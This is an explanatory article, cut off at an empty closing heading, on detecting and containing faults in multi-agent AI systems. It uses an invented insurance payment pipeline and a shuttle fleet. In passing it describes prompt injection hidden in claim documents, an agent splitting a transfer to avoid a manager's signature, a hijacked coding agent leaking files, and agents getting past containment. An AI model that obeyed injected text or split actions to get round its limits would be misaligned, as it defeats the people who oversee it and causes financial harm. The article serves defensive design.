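# Handling faulty and unexpected component behaviour in systems of autonomous agents, and fitting the response to the domain

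## What counts as a misbehaving component

A system of autonomous agents is a group of programs, or machines controlled by programs, that each pursue a task with little human direction and affect what the others do. Some of these systems consist only of software, such as a group of programs built on large language models (LLMs, which generate text in response to instructions) that share office work. Others, such as warehouse robots and driverless vehicles, act in the physical world. In all of them, components break, slow down, misread each other's messages or act outside their task. Builders of computers and industrial control systems developed many of the methods for handling these problems long before LLMs existed, and much of the current work is to find out which of those methods remain effective when the component is an LLM.

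### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an LLM-based agent by a loop. The agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and begins again. The model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions (a database query, an e-mail, a payment order) and feeds the results back as new input. A self-driving car also has such a loop. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition because it has no loop.

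Agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect what another does or knows. The link may be a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write, so two agents that never exchange messages can still interfere with each other through a shared calendar. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent or plain program that splits up the work, assigns the pieces and collects the results. A handoff passes work or information from one agent to another. At the companies Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026, customer-facing systems kept handoffs simple. A router agent sent each query to a specialist agent with the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding but makes the system less flexible.

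### Two invented systems

An insurer might settle claims for damaged cars with a pipeline of four LLM-based agents. The intake agent reads the claimant's form, photographs and invoices and writes a claim record. The assessment agent compares the record with the policy and proposes an amount. The fraud-check agent compares the claim with earlier ones and clears it or refers it to a human investigator. The payment agent instructs the bank to pay. A small orchestrating program passes the record from each agent to the next. All four agents run on the same language model, which the insurer rents from an outside provider. Once the bank has made a transfer, the insurer can ask for the money back but cannot undo the payment.

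A second example is a fleet of driverless shuttles that carry passengers along fixed routes through a town, among ordinary traffic. Each shuttle is an agent with cameras, a laser range sensor, a planning program, steering and brakes. The shuttles send each other obstacle warnings by radio, a dispatch program assigns the routes, and staff in a control room can speak to passengers or order a shuttle to stop. Every shuttle runs the same version of the software. A wrong payment may go unnoticed for weeks before it hurts anyone, while a shuttle that fails to detect a pedestrian leaves perhaps a second or two to prevent a collision. This interval, the time to harm, explains much of the difference in how the operators of the two systems should respond.

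### From fault to failure

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system. The subdivision stops where looking further inside is impossible or of no interest, so what counts as a component depends on who is asking. The dispatch program treats a whole shuttle as one component, while the mechanic has to consider its many parts. The insurer has to treat the rented model as a single component because it cannot inspect the inside of the model. In practice, anything that can misbehave separately is worth listing as a component, including tools, sensors, memory stores and message channels as well as agents.

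The same paper distinguishes three words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that somebody outside the component then receives.

Suppose an insurer's intake agent was never told that some countries use a comma as the decimal point. This omission is a fault, but it stays dormant while all invoices are domestic. Then a claimant submits a foreign garage bill for 840,00, and the agent enters 84,000 in the claim record. That entry is an error. When the agent passes the record to the assessment agent, the intake agent has failed, because it has delivered incorrect service, but the insurer's system as a whole has not. For the assessment agent, the bad record is an external fault, which starts the same sequence again. The system fails only when the payment agent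 orders a transfer of 84,000.

Many errors never get that far. The claimant may withdraw before anything uses the wrong entry, a corrected invoice may overwrite it, or redundancy in the system may catch it. An error can therefore spread at each handoff, but a check there can also stop it.

There is no fixed rule for how far back to look for the fault. The insurer's operators may blame the intake agent, its developers may blame the missing instruction, and the model's provider may blame a gap in the training data. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell acknowledge this in an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, where they define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error" and explain that the concept exists so that the search for causes can stop somewhere.

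### What misbehaviour looks like from outside

Until the cause of a failure is known, operators see only the component's behaviour. Avižienis and colleagues classify failures by whether the content or the timing of a service is wrong, whether a warning accompanies the failure, whether all recipients see the same thing, and how severe the consequences are. Most failures described this way fall into five classes.

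| Behaviour | In the claims pipeline | In the shuttle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The fraud-check agent returns nothing and claims pile up behind it | A shuttle stops sending its position |
| Lateness | The fraud-check result arrives after the payment has gone out | An obstacle warning arrives after the shuttle has reached the obstacle |
| Wrong value | The claim record shows 84,000 for a bill of 840 | The range sensor reports 30 metres to a pedestrian who is 10 metres away |
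| Partial failure | After a model update the intake agent still reads typed invoices well but misreads more handwritten ones | The cameras work by day and miss pedestrians at dusk |
| Byzantine fault | The orchestrating program sends "cleared" to the payment agent and "pending" to the fraud-check agent for the same claim | A shuttle reports to the vehicle behind it that it is moving, and to dispatch that it has stopped |

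In the 2004 paper, partial failure means a degraded mode in which a system still offers some of its functions, or offers them slowly. The specification may provide for this. A component that keeps responding while its work quietly gets worse is a harder case for operators. Engineers often call this a gray failure, and a check that only tests whether the component is still running will not detect it.

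In a Byzantine fault, a component may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients. The cause need not be malicious and can be as simple as a loose connector. Simple comparison between recipients fails against such a component, and a group needs more healthy members to outvote it than to outvote a silent one.

LLM-based agents are especially prone to producing wrong values without warning. Reid and colleagues list fabricated answers, a tendency to lose track of long tasks, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and misstated confidence. A fabricated invoice number is harder to notice than a crashed program because it leaves no gap and looks like any other invoice number.

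### The same behaviour from different causes

None of these classes explains why the component misbehaved. A payout that is far too large, for example, can result from a defect, such as the missing instruction about commas, or from a bad input, such as a scan that has lost its decimal point. A claimant might also have hidden a sentence in an attached document telling any AI system that reads it to approve the maximum amount, an attack called prompt injection. Or the assessment agent may have misread its goal, making generous offers because its instructions ask for few customer complaints and such offers draw few.

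In the remaining case, the system fails even though every agent behaves acceptably. The intake agent records amounts in cents and the assessment agent reads them as whole euros, each as its own specification allows. Inspecting either agent alone reveals no fault. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Isotopes AI, gives a similar case in which one sub-agent assumes that the financial year ends in December, another assumes March, and the parent agent receives conflicting figures without seeing the assumptions behind them. A deadlock in which several agents each wait for another's output is also invisible when any one of them is inspected alone. Reid and colleagues conclude that some bad outcomes have no single point of failure, so it is a mistake to search for one culprit.

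The older taxonomy, by Avižienis and colleagues, is much finer. It classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault arose in development or in use, inside or outside the system, by accident or by intent. This gives 256 possible combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Two of their points apply well to agents. The first is that an outside attack normally succeeds only because of a vulnerability, which is an existing internal fault. If an agent obeys the hidden sentence in the claimant's document, the failure therefore has two causes, the claimant who wrote it and a design in which the agent treats document text as an instruction. The second concerns deliberate decisions made without ill intent, usually to save money or gain speed. If the insurer drops a second check on large payments because it slows settlement, people will probably recognise that decision as a fault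 only after a failure.

### Why "unexpected" is wider than "faulty"

A service can comply with its written specification and still fail if the specification did not describe what the system was for. Some failures are therefore "subjective and disputable", as Avižienis and colleagues concede, and people may recognise them only by their consequences. Suppose every shuttle in a fleet follows the rule of pulling over when its sensors become unreliable. If a cloudburst disables all their sensors within the same minute, the shuttles could all follow the rule and still block the fire engine by stopping along the only street out of the fire station.

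Behaviour can also be new and harmless. Klein and Dellarocas's 1998 paper, *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses "exception" for any departure from ideal collaboration, including unexpected opportunities to merge two tasks or drop one. If the payment agent combines two transfers to the same garage into one, it has departed from its usual behaviour and may have helped the insurer slightly. For physical agents, even the limits of usual behaviour are imprecise. *Detection and Diagnosis of Deviations in Distributed Systems of Autonomous Agents*, a project description from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, rejects yes-or-no compliance as unrealistic in an uncertain world. It proposes an envelope of acceptable behaviour, perhaps with a measure of how acceptable each course of events is.

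The term aberrant behaviour covers all of these cases, since it means any departure from what somebody specified or expected, whatever the cause. Such a broad definition makes monitoring harder. A monitor (a part of the system that observes components and raises alarms) will miss the row of parked shuttles if it checks only written rules, and will raise a false alarm over the combined transfer if it reacts to anything new.

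### How LLM-based systems have failed so far

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count failures in these systems. Its dataset contains 1,642 traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did, from seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems, running on language models from 2025 or earlier. Human experts closely analysed 150 traces and identified 14 failure modes, which form the MAST taxonomy. The annotators' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

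The 14 modes fall into three classes. System design flaws, such as agents violating the task's constraints or repeating completed steps, make up about 44 percent of the recorded failures (the sum of the individual modes' shares). Misalignment between agents, meaning poor communication or collaboration, accounts for about 32 percent. The remaining 24 percent are verification failures, in which the system stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all.

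These percentages are less reliable than the categories. An LLM assigned most of the labels, the models are now old, and the shares changed as the collection grew. An earlier version of the paper, with about 200 traces, had 42, 37 and 21 percent, though the order of the classes was the same. MAST also mixes behaviour, such as "repeats a step", with causes, such as a flawed system design. The 2004 vocabulary separates the two. The verification class concerns a second component, the checker that should have caught another component's error, so one wrong answer can involve two failures.

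Later work suggests that the list is incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares MAST with three cases observed among agents that had to agree on probabilities for market questions. Two of the cases fit existing entries. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance, much as a payment agent might trust a claim record. In the third case, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates, which matches no single entry cleanly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. Its taxonomy is based only on multi-round exchanges that ended in a wrong answer,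 so it can describe how such exchanges fail but not how often.

### Detect, contain, trace, recover

A response to aberrant behaviour has four stages: detect it, contain it by limiting what the component can affect, trace the cause, and recover by repairing the damage and restoring service. These stages predate software agents. The parts in the electronic computers of the late 1940s were so unreliable that builders ran calculations in duplicate and compared the results, or in triplicate and took a majority vote. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* credits Avižienis with joining detection, diagnosis and recovery into the concept of a fault-tolerant system in 1967. Control engineers developed fault detection and isolation, in which a program compares sensor readings with the predictions of a model of the plant and uses the differences to locate the faulty part. In the 1990s researchers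 applied the idea to software agents. Kaminka and Tambe, in *What is Wrong With Us?* (1998), studied agents that monitor their own behaviour and diagnose failures of the whole team, while Klein and Dellarocas moved the job from the working agents to a shared service. Each agent registers a model of its normal behaviour with the service, which then creates "sentinels", small agents that look for the known ways in which such behaviour fails. When a sentinel raises an alarm, a diagnosis agent ranks possible causes and a resolution agent draws up a plan. This design diagnoses before it intervenes, which suits an insurer with a backlog of unpaid claims far better than a shuttle that must stop at once for a pedestrian. Sentinels can themselves fail or become a bottleneck, so Klein and Dellarocas suggested running redundant copies of them.

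## Deriving the requirements from the risks of the domain

The right response to a silent component depends on the domain. An insurer can let claims wait when its fraud-check agent stops responding, but a shuttle has to brake when its range sensor does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish a failure mode, which is a mechanism by which a system can fail, from a risk, which also includes how probable the failure is and how severe its consequences are. They describe six failure modes of multi-agent systems but deliberately leave out severity, because it depends on where an organisation deploys the agents. The operator therefore has to assess severity, and engineers usually do this with a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and for the constraints that would prevent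 it.

### How the payment agent can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Its purpose, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2018), is to establish how items or processes might fail to perform their function, so that people can decide what to do about it. The analyst writes down what a component is for, lists the ways it could fail, and traces the effect of each failure on the component and on the whole system. According to BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)*, the standard applies to software and human action as well as hardware, but it gives no specific guidance for safety applications.

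The payment agent's function is to order one transfer of the approved amount to the right account. An analyst might begin like this:

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | The bank has changed its interface | The garage keeps the claimant's car | An approved claim without a bank confirmation |
| Wrong amount | The agent reads cents as euros | A large overpayment | A mismatch with the approved record |
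| Wrong account | The agent copies an account number from an attached letter | A stranger receives the money | An account that belongs to neither claimant nor garage |
| Double transfer | The bank confirms late and the agent tries again | The insurer pays twice | Two transfers with one claim number |
| False report of success | The agent misreads a rejection | The insurer closes an unpaid claim | A bank statement that disagrees with the agent's log |

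*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends such tables to failures typical of AI. Its entry for unsafe actions lists causes such as ambiguous operating procedures, excess permissions and mistaken targets. The warning signs include attempts to reach credentials or make destructive calls. The controls include minimal permissions, an independent check before the action, and rollback.

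The analyst then has to rank the rows. Traditional FMEA multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection into a risk priority number, so very different failures can get the same score. If the insurer rates a payment to a stranger 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 3 for detection, and a missing transfer 3, 6 and 3, both score 54. *Limitations of FMEAs*, a help page from the software vendor PTC, warns that such rankings can be highly subjective. The 2018 edition of the IEC standard added alternative ways of calculating them.

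Pan and colleagues use a simpler measure, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also warn that the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. If 999 of 1,000 failures cost an insurer 50 each and one costs 500,000, the true average is about 550, but an insurer that has seen only a hundred failures will most likely estimate it at 50.

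### Which of its actions are unsafe

FMEA takes one failure at a time and assumes that everything else works as designed. PTC's page therefore lists timing, sequence and multiple failures among the things FMEA explains poorly. FMEA would also have trouble with the two agents that disagreed about cents and euros, since neither agent had failed.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's accident research, looks for such cases. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises her view, most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, while FMEA deals with broken components. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the practical manual, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method in four steps.

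The analyst begins with the losses that matter. For the insurer, these include paying money it does not owe and leaving an entitled claimant without a car. A hazard is a system state that can lead to such a loss, for example a transfer on its way to the bank without a valid approval.

The next step is to model who controls what. The orchestrating program controls the payment agent, and the agent controls the insurer's bank account through transfer instructions. The bank sends confirmations as feedback. Staff can cancel a transfer that is still in the queue.

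In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows these for the payment agent's transfer instruction and, for comparison, a shuttle's brake command.

| The action is unsafe when ... | Transfer instruction | Brake command |
|---|---|---|
| withheld | The agent never orders an approved payment | The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian |
| given | The agent pays a claim that is under investigation | The shuttle brakes hard on an empty road and a standing passenger falls |
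| mistimed or out of order | The agent pays before the fraud-check result arrives | The shuttle brakes too late to stop |
| stopped too soon or prolonged | The agent keeps paying weekly for a hire car after the claimant's own car is back | The shuttle releases the brake while the pedestrian is still in front of it |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. The payment agent might pay too early because the orchestrating program treats a missing answer from the fraud-check agent as a clearance. Or the fraud-check agent might clear a claim of 800, after which the claimant uploads a new invoice for 8,000 and the payment agent finds a valid clearance on file. In the second case, every component worked as intended, a possibility that *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also raises for control loops in general. The resulting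 constraint is specific enough to program: a transfer requires a clearance for the same version of the claim record.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use this kind of analysis to derive enforceable rules. Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and e-mails the people affected. When the user books a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a work meeting and tells a colleague why. No attacker is involved. The researchers list the people the agent affects and what each values, then identify possible losses from those values. From these losses they derive requirements, such as keeping private reasons out of notifications, and rewrite them as precise rules about which data may flow into which tool.

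A program outside the agent would check every tool call against four lists: flows it always blocks, steps it always requires, flows it allows without asking, and flows that need the user's confirmation. For the insurer, a transfer without a clearance belongs on the list of blocked flows, and an unusually large transfer on the list that needs confirmation. Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the design with a tool that searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The tool found leaks only when the model lacked the rules. This shows that the rules are consistent with the goal, but the team had not yet built the program that would enforce them on a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, because a private appointment labelled "public" would pass.

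Organisations may want an LLM to draft the hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards including unlogged model calls and a report e-mailed while validation errors remain open.

### When nobody can list the actions

The payment agent's tables are short because it has one function and one important action. If the insurer also gives it a web browser and the ability to write and run programs, an analyst can no longer complete the tables. FMEA needs a list of functions that can fail, and STPA needs a list of control actions, but an agent that runs code can compose new control actions.

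Suppose the agent may transfer at most 10,000 at a time and has an approved claim for 12,000 that needs a manager's signature. It could send three transfers of 4,000 without the signature. Each would be within its limit, so an analyst who considered only single transfers would find nothing wrong. Doshi and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure, in which an attacker's hidden instructions led a coding agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text were ordinary actions for that agent. In the cyber security evaluations that Pan and colleagues cite, agents got past their nominal containment and affected real systems.

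One remedy is to narrow the agent's scope. Doshi and colleagues chose a task-specific agent because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. A narrower agent is less flexible, though, and flexibility is often the reason for using an LLM.

The other remedy is to constrain effects, since there are few kinds of loss to prevent even when the possible actions are endless. A rule that no money may leave on a claim of more than 10,000 until a manager has signed stops all three transfers, and would stop any other way of splitting the money. Pan and colleagues advise comparing an action's target and purpose with what the task authorises, since a harmful command may not look suspicious. But the operator can enforce such a rule only where the effect passes through a point it controls. Transfers pass through the bank's interface with the amount in a fixed field,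 whereas a promise in an e-mail has no such field. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues also cite, the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares without needing special permission.

### Seven properties of a domain

A hazard analysis produces constraints. Who must enforce them, how quickly and how cautiously all depend on the domain, and seven properties account for most of the differences between domains.

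| Property | Claims pipeline | Shuttle fleet | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost money, delayed repairs | Death or serious injury | How much evidence an intervention needs |
| Time to harm | Hours, until the bank executes the transfer | About 1.5 seconds | Whether a human can take part |
| Reversibility | The insurer can ask for its money back | An injury may be permanent | Whether checks may come after the action |
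| Safe state | Hold all payments | Stand still, though not on a level crossing | What a component does when in doubt |
| Coupling | Four agents share one model and trust each other's records | Every shuttle runs the same software | How far containment must reach |
| Attackers | Fraudsters profit from every weakness | Few, but a forged radio warning could stop traffic | Whether past fault rates predict future ones |
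| Who bears the harm | Claimants wait, the insurer overpays | Passengers and passers-by | Whose costs count |

A safe state is often safe only for a limited time. Holding every payment is harmless for an afternoon, but after two weeks some claimants will have lost work because they had no car. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot reach a safe state by switching off.

The error rates of coupled agents cannot simply be multiplied. If the assessment agent gets one claim in 100 wrong and the fraud-check agent misses one error in 100, the combined error rate is one claim in 10,000 only if the two fail independently. Pan and colleagues report strong joint failure among agents that run on the same model, and warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence. In the worst case, the fraud-check agent misreads exactly the documents that the assessment agent misreads,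 and the rate stays at one in 100.

Attackers make rare failures frequent. A document layout that confuses the intake agent might occur by chance once in a million claims, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it every time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a scenario close to the insurer's. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and lets it approve payments. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so gains all the agent's permissions. The payments then appear in the logs under a trusted name, which delays detection.

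The agencies tell organisations to classify agent actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They do not list time to harm, although it can rule out a safeguard that the other three criteria would support.

### The time budget

A response prevents harm only if it finishes in time:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Engineers in older fields have names for the right-hand side. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the "fault tolerant time interval" is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. In the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, "process safety time" is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event. Both intervals end at the hazardous event, which may come slightly before any harm, so using them gives a designer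 a small margin.

Suppose the insurer's bank executes each transfer four hours after receiving the instruction. A monitor compares new transfers with claim records once an hour, so detection takes up to 60 minutes. It then takes up to 90 minutes for a reviewer to become free, 20 for the review and 5 to cancel the transfer. The total is at most 175 of the 240 minutes available, so human review is fast enough during working hours. But if the reviewers start at eight, they can't stop a transfer that the agent orders at two in the morning, because the bank executes it at six.

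A shuttle moving at 5 metres per second towards a pedestrian 7.5 metres ahead will reach them in 1.5 seconds unless it brakes. A 20-minute review would take 800 times as long. Even a controller who was already watching the right camera would use most of the 1.5 seconds noticing the problem and pressing a button, so the decision has to come from a program that the designers have authorised in advance. Detection might take 0.3 seconds, the decision 0.1, and hard braking at 5 metres per second squared 1 second, for a total of 1.4 seconds, just within the limit.

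At 8 metres per second, with the pedestrian 12 metres ahead, the time to harm is again 1.5 seconds, but braking alone takes 1.6 seconds. The response fails the test, yet the shuttle would still stop in time, after 9.6 metres, because braking also delays the collision. The simple sum is therefore conservative for actions that delay the harm, and a designer can compare distances instead.

The insurer can gain far more time from the same effect. If a program automatically holds every suspicious transfer, which takes less than a second, the four-hour deadline no longer applies and the night-time alarm can wait until morning. The hold does create a new, longer deadline, because the claimant is now waiting for money. When a time budget does not balance, the designer can speed up one of the steps, take the human out of the decision, or lengthen the time to harm by making the vehicle drive more slowly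 or the insurer pay later. If none of these works, the agent should not be authorised to take that action.

All of these sums need worst-case times, because a monitor that averages 40 minutes but occasionally takes five hours will miss the insurer's deadline when it does.

### How sure to be before acting

Monitors rarely deliver certainty. Suppose that, given everything the monitor has observed, a transfer is faulty with probability *p*, and the insurer can either hold it or let it go. Holding a sound transfer costs C_false, and letting a faulty one go costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, holding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false and letting go has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Holding is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

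*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless hold costs the insurer 200 in staff time and delay, and a missed fault costs 20,000, the threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1 percent. For a shuttle, a needless emergency stop might cost 500 and failing to detect a pedestrian 1,000,000. The shuttle should therefore act at a probability of about 0.05 percent, one-twentieth of the insurer's threshold.

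The operator can derive the same threshold without putting a price on a life, which many people object to. It can instead decide how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one collision. Costs of 500 for a needless stop and 1,000,000 for a collision are equivalent to accepting 2,000 stops. If the operator doesn't choose a ratio, the shuttles' behaviour will still imply one.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

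- **The probability is calibrated.** Of all the cases to which the monitor assigns 1 percent, about one in 100 must really be faulty. Pan and colleagues distinguish this from discrimination, the ability to rank bad cases above good ones, and point out that a system can do well at one and badly at the other. An LLM's own statement that it is 99 percent sure is not a calibrated probability unless someone has checked it against outcomes.
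- **The intervention works.** If a hold prevents only half the loss, the insurer's threshold rises to about 2 percent.
- **There are only two options.** A shuttle can also slow down, which costs less than an emergency stop and is therefore worth doing at a lower probability.
- **Each decision stands alone and only average cost matters.** Neither holds if reviewers are already busy or if one loss could ruin the company.

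The costs must also include those that fall on other people. An insurer that counts only its own expenses might put the cost of a needless hold at 5, because the claimant bears the rest. Its threshold for holding a claim would then drop from 1 percent to 0.025 percent, and it would hold far too many honest claims while appearing careful.

### Why most alarms are false

The probability that an alarm signals a real fault depends on how common faults are and how good the monitor is. Suppose an insurer's agents make 100,000 handoffs a day, and one in 1,000 is faulty. The monitor catches 95 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of sound handoffs.

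| | Faulty handoffs | Sound handoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of 2,093 alarms are real, about 4.5 percent, but this is well above the insurer's threshold of 1 percent, so the monitor is still useful. At the costs given earlier, the false alarms cost about 400,000 a day and the true ones prevent losses of 1.9 million. The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each decision is independent of the others. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take about 700 hours a day, the work of 87 people, and reviewers who see so many false alarms tend to become less attentive.

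If only one handoff in 10,000 is faulty, the same monitor produces 9 or 10 true alarms among about 2,000 false ones. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the alarms are real, which is below the threshold, so the insurer would do better to let those transfers go through. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a vendor's advertised "95 percent detection, 2 percent false alarms" whether the alarms will be worth acting on.

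In the original example, detecting every fault would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2 to 0.1 percent would raise it to almost half. When faults are rare, working to reduce false alarms usually achieves more than working to improve detection.

Operators can also sort findings by severity before a human sees them. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using an early-stage agent system for auditing and synthetic company documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs, and fixed rules sent 243 of them to human investigators. However, 220 of those 243 arose because hidden files in the test set-up had inflated the count of expected documents. The monitors also reacted no differently to documents with deliberate errors than to clean ones,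 because the system treated every document as an invoice and this defect masked the effect of the errors. The study, led by a company that works on agent reliability, shows that severity rules can reduce the workload, but not that they select the findings that most need investigation.

### The case for one common response

There is a good argument for skipping much of this work. A common set of mechanisms spreads the cost of development over many users, who together find more defects than one insurer could. Small organisations may have nobody who can carry out an STPA, and a badly chosen local threshold can be worse than a sensible default. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by six agencies, addresses government, critical infrastructure and industry with a single set of recommendations. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency and one of the six, summarises the risks under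 five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability (NSA, 2026). The measures include minimal permissions, detailed logs, rollback to a known good version and human approval for high-impact actions.

Most of these would help both the insurer and the shuttle operator. However, the recommended default, that agents should stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios, suits the payment agent better than the shuttle. The payment agent has hours to wait for a reviewer. A shuttle can stop, but no reviewer will answer within 1.5 seconds, and stopping on a level crossing is dangerous. Rollback is also of limited use for the shuttle because it restores software but cannot undo a pedestrian's injury.

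The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, where stopping is usually harmless. They also recommend STPA and tell organisations to classify actions by impact and reversibility, which requires knowledge of the domain. The agencies support common mechanisms, using scenarios rather than measurements as evidence, but do not claim that one response suits everyone.

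Organisations can arguably share mechanisms, but not deadlines, thresholds or safe states. Boston and colleagues similarly argue that monitor types, severity levels and alarm routing can move between document-based workflows in fields such as auditing, insurance and medical records. They think organisations must still rebuild the evaluators and recalibrate the severity ratings and thresholds for each new domain. They have tested their approach in only one synthetic audit procedure, so the claim about transfer remains a prediction.

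The reply needs two corrections. First, a deadline can rule out a mechanism however well it is tuned. If three language models need four seconds to vote on whether an object is a pedestrian, no threshold makes the vote useful to the shuttle. Second, two insurers with similar claims and the same bank have almost the same deadlines and costs, so they could share their numbers as well as their software. How much two domains can share depends on how closely their properties agree, and the name of the industry is only a rough guide to that.

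The requirements also depend on who controls each component. Reid and colleagues show in their 2026 framework that the available controls and the people who can use them change when agents from several organisations interact. An insurer, for example, can stop its own payment agent at once, but if a garage's agent sends false invoices, the insurer can only refuse them and ask the garage to act.

Tailored settings also become outdated. One hazard listed in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) is that safeguards no longer match the capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model. Pan and colleagues likewise treat evidence of reliability as valid only while the model, its tools and its operating conditions stay materially the same. If the insurer's provider replaces the rented model, the rate of false alarms may change suddenly, and a threshold chosen for the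 old model may no longer be suitable.

A shared product can make this easier to manage by requiring each customer to make the decisions that depend on the domain. A vendor could sell the insurer and the shuttle operator the same control software but require each of them to enter a deadline, an alarm threshold and a safe state for every action before it will run. If the vendor instead set "wait for a human" as the default, the payment agent would hold its transfer until morning, but the shuttle would keep moving while it waited.

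## Detecting faulty or unexpected behaviour

Deadlines and alarm thresholds only help once a monitor has detected something. Monitors differ mainly in how much knowledge of correct behaviour they require. Checking that the fraud-check agent still responds takes no knowledge of insurance, while checking that its response is right takes almost as much as doing the agent's job. The table lists the main types, roughly from least to most knowledge required.

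| Detector | Catches | Misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat or timeout | Crashes, hangs, lost connections | Wrong answers that arrive on time | The waiting period | Almost nothing |
| Schema or range check | Missing fields, impossible values | Plausible wrong values | Milliseconds | Defining every field |
| Rule over a sequence of actions | Skipped steps, forbidden orders | Steps done badly, anything without a rule | Milliseconds | A hazard analysis and trustworthy event records |
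| Residual | Faulty sensors, drift, missing money | Faults that distort the prediction too | One or more measurements | A model of the process |
| Statistical anomaly detector | Unusual runs, including some that nobody foresaw | Faults that resemble normal work | Under a second once the data exist | Many normal runs, retraining after changes |
| Second model as judge | Some errors of meaning | Confident false claims | Seconds | A fee for every judgement |

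### Silence and delay

A heartbeat is a short signal that a component sends at fixed intervals. If a shuttle reports its position every half-second and the dispatch program raises an alarm after three missing reports, the alarm comes between 1 and 1.5 seconds after the shuttle fails. That is soon enough to reroute other shuttles, but it leaves little or no time to save a pedestrian. The components inside a shuttle therefore need to send heartbeats much more often.

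A timeout limits how long one component waits for another's answer. It works better for tools than for agents, whose working time varies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications and published the resulting 275 traces as a benchmark, AgentChaosBench. When they delayed a tool by about 15 seconds, the median increase in recorded time was 15.0 seconds. When they delayed an agent's reply by the same amount, the change ranged from a 3-second decrease to a 26-second increase, because the receiving agent's working time varied between runs.

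Neither method detects a gray failure. An operator can do better by regularly sending the agent a test claim with a known answer, which takes one model call per test.

### Checks at the handoff

A schema specifies which fields a record must have and what type of value each may contain. The claim record with 84,000 instead of 840 passes a schema check because both are numbers. A range check that compares the amount with the car's market value would catch it. If the intake agent had written 480, the record would pass the range check too, but comparing the amount with the sum of the invoice lines would reveal the error. A schema can also prevent the confusion between cents and euros by requiring a unit with every amount.

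Strict schemas can lead LLM-based agents to invent data. For example, an agent that cannot read an invoice number may make one up if the schema rejects an empty field, so the schema should include "unreadable" as a valid entry.

### Rules over sequences of actions

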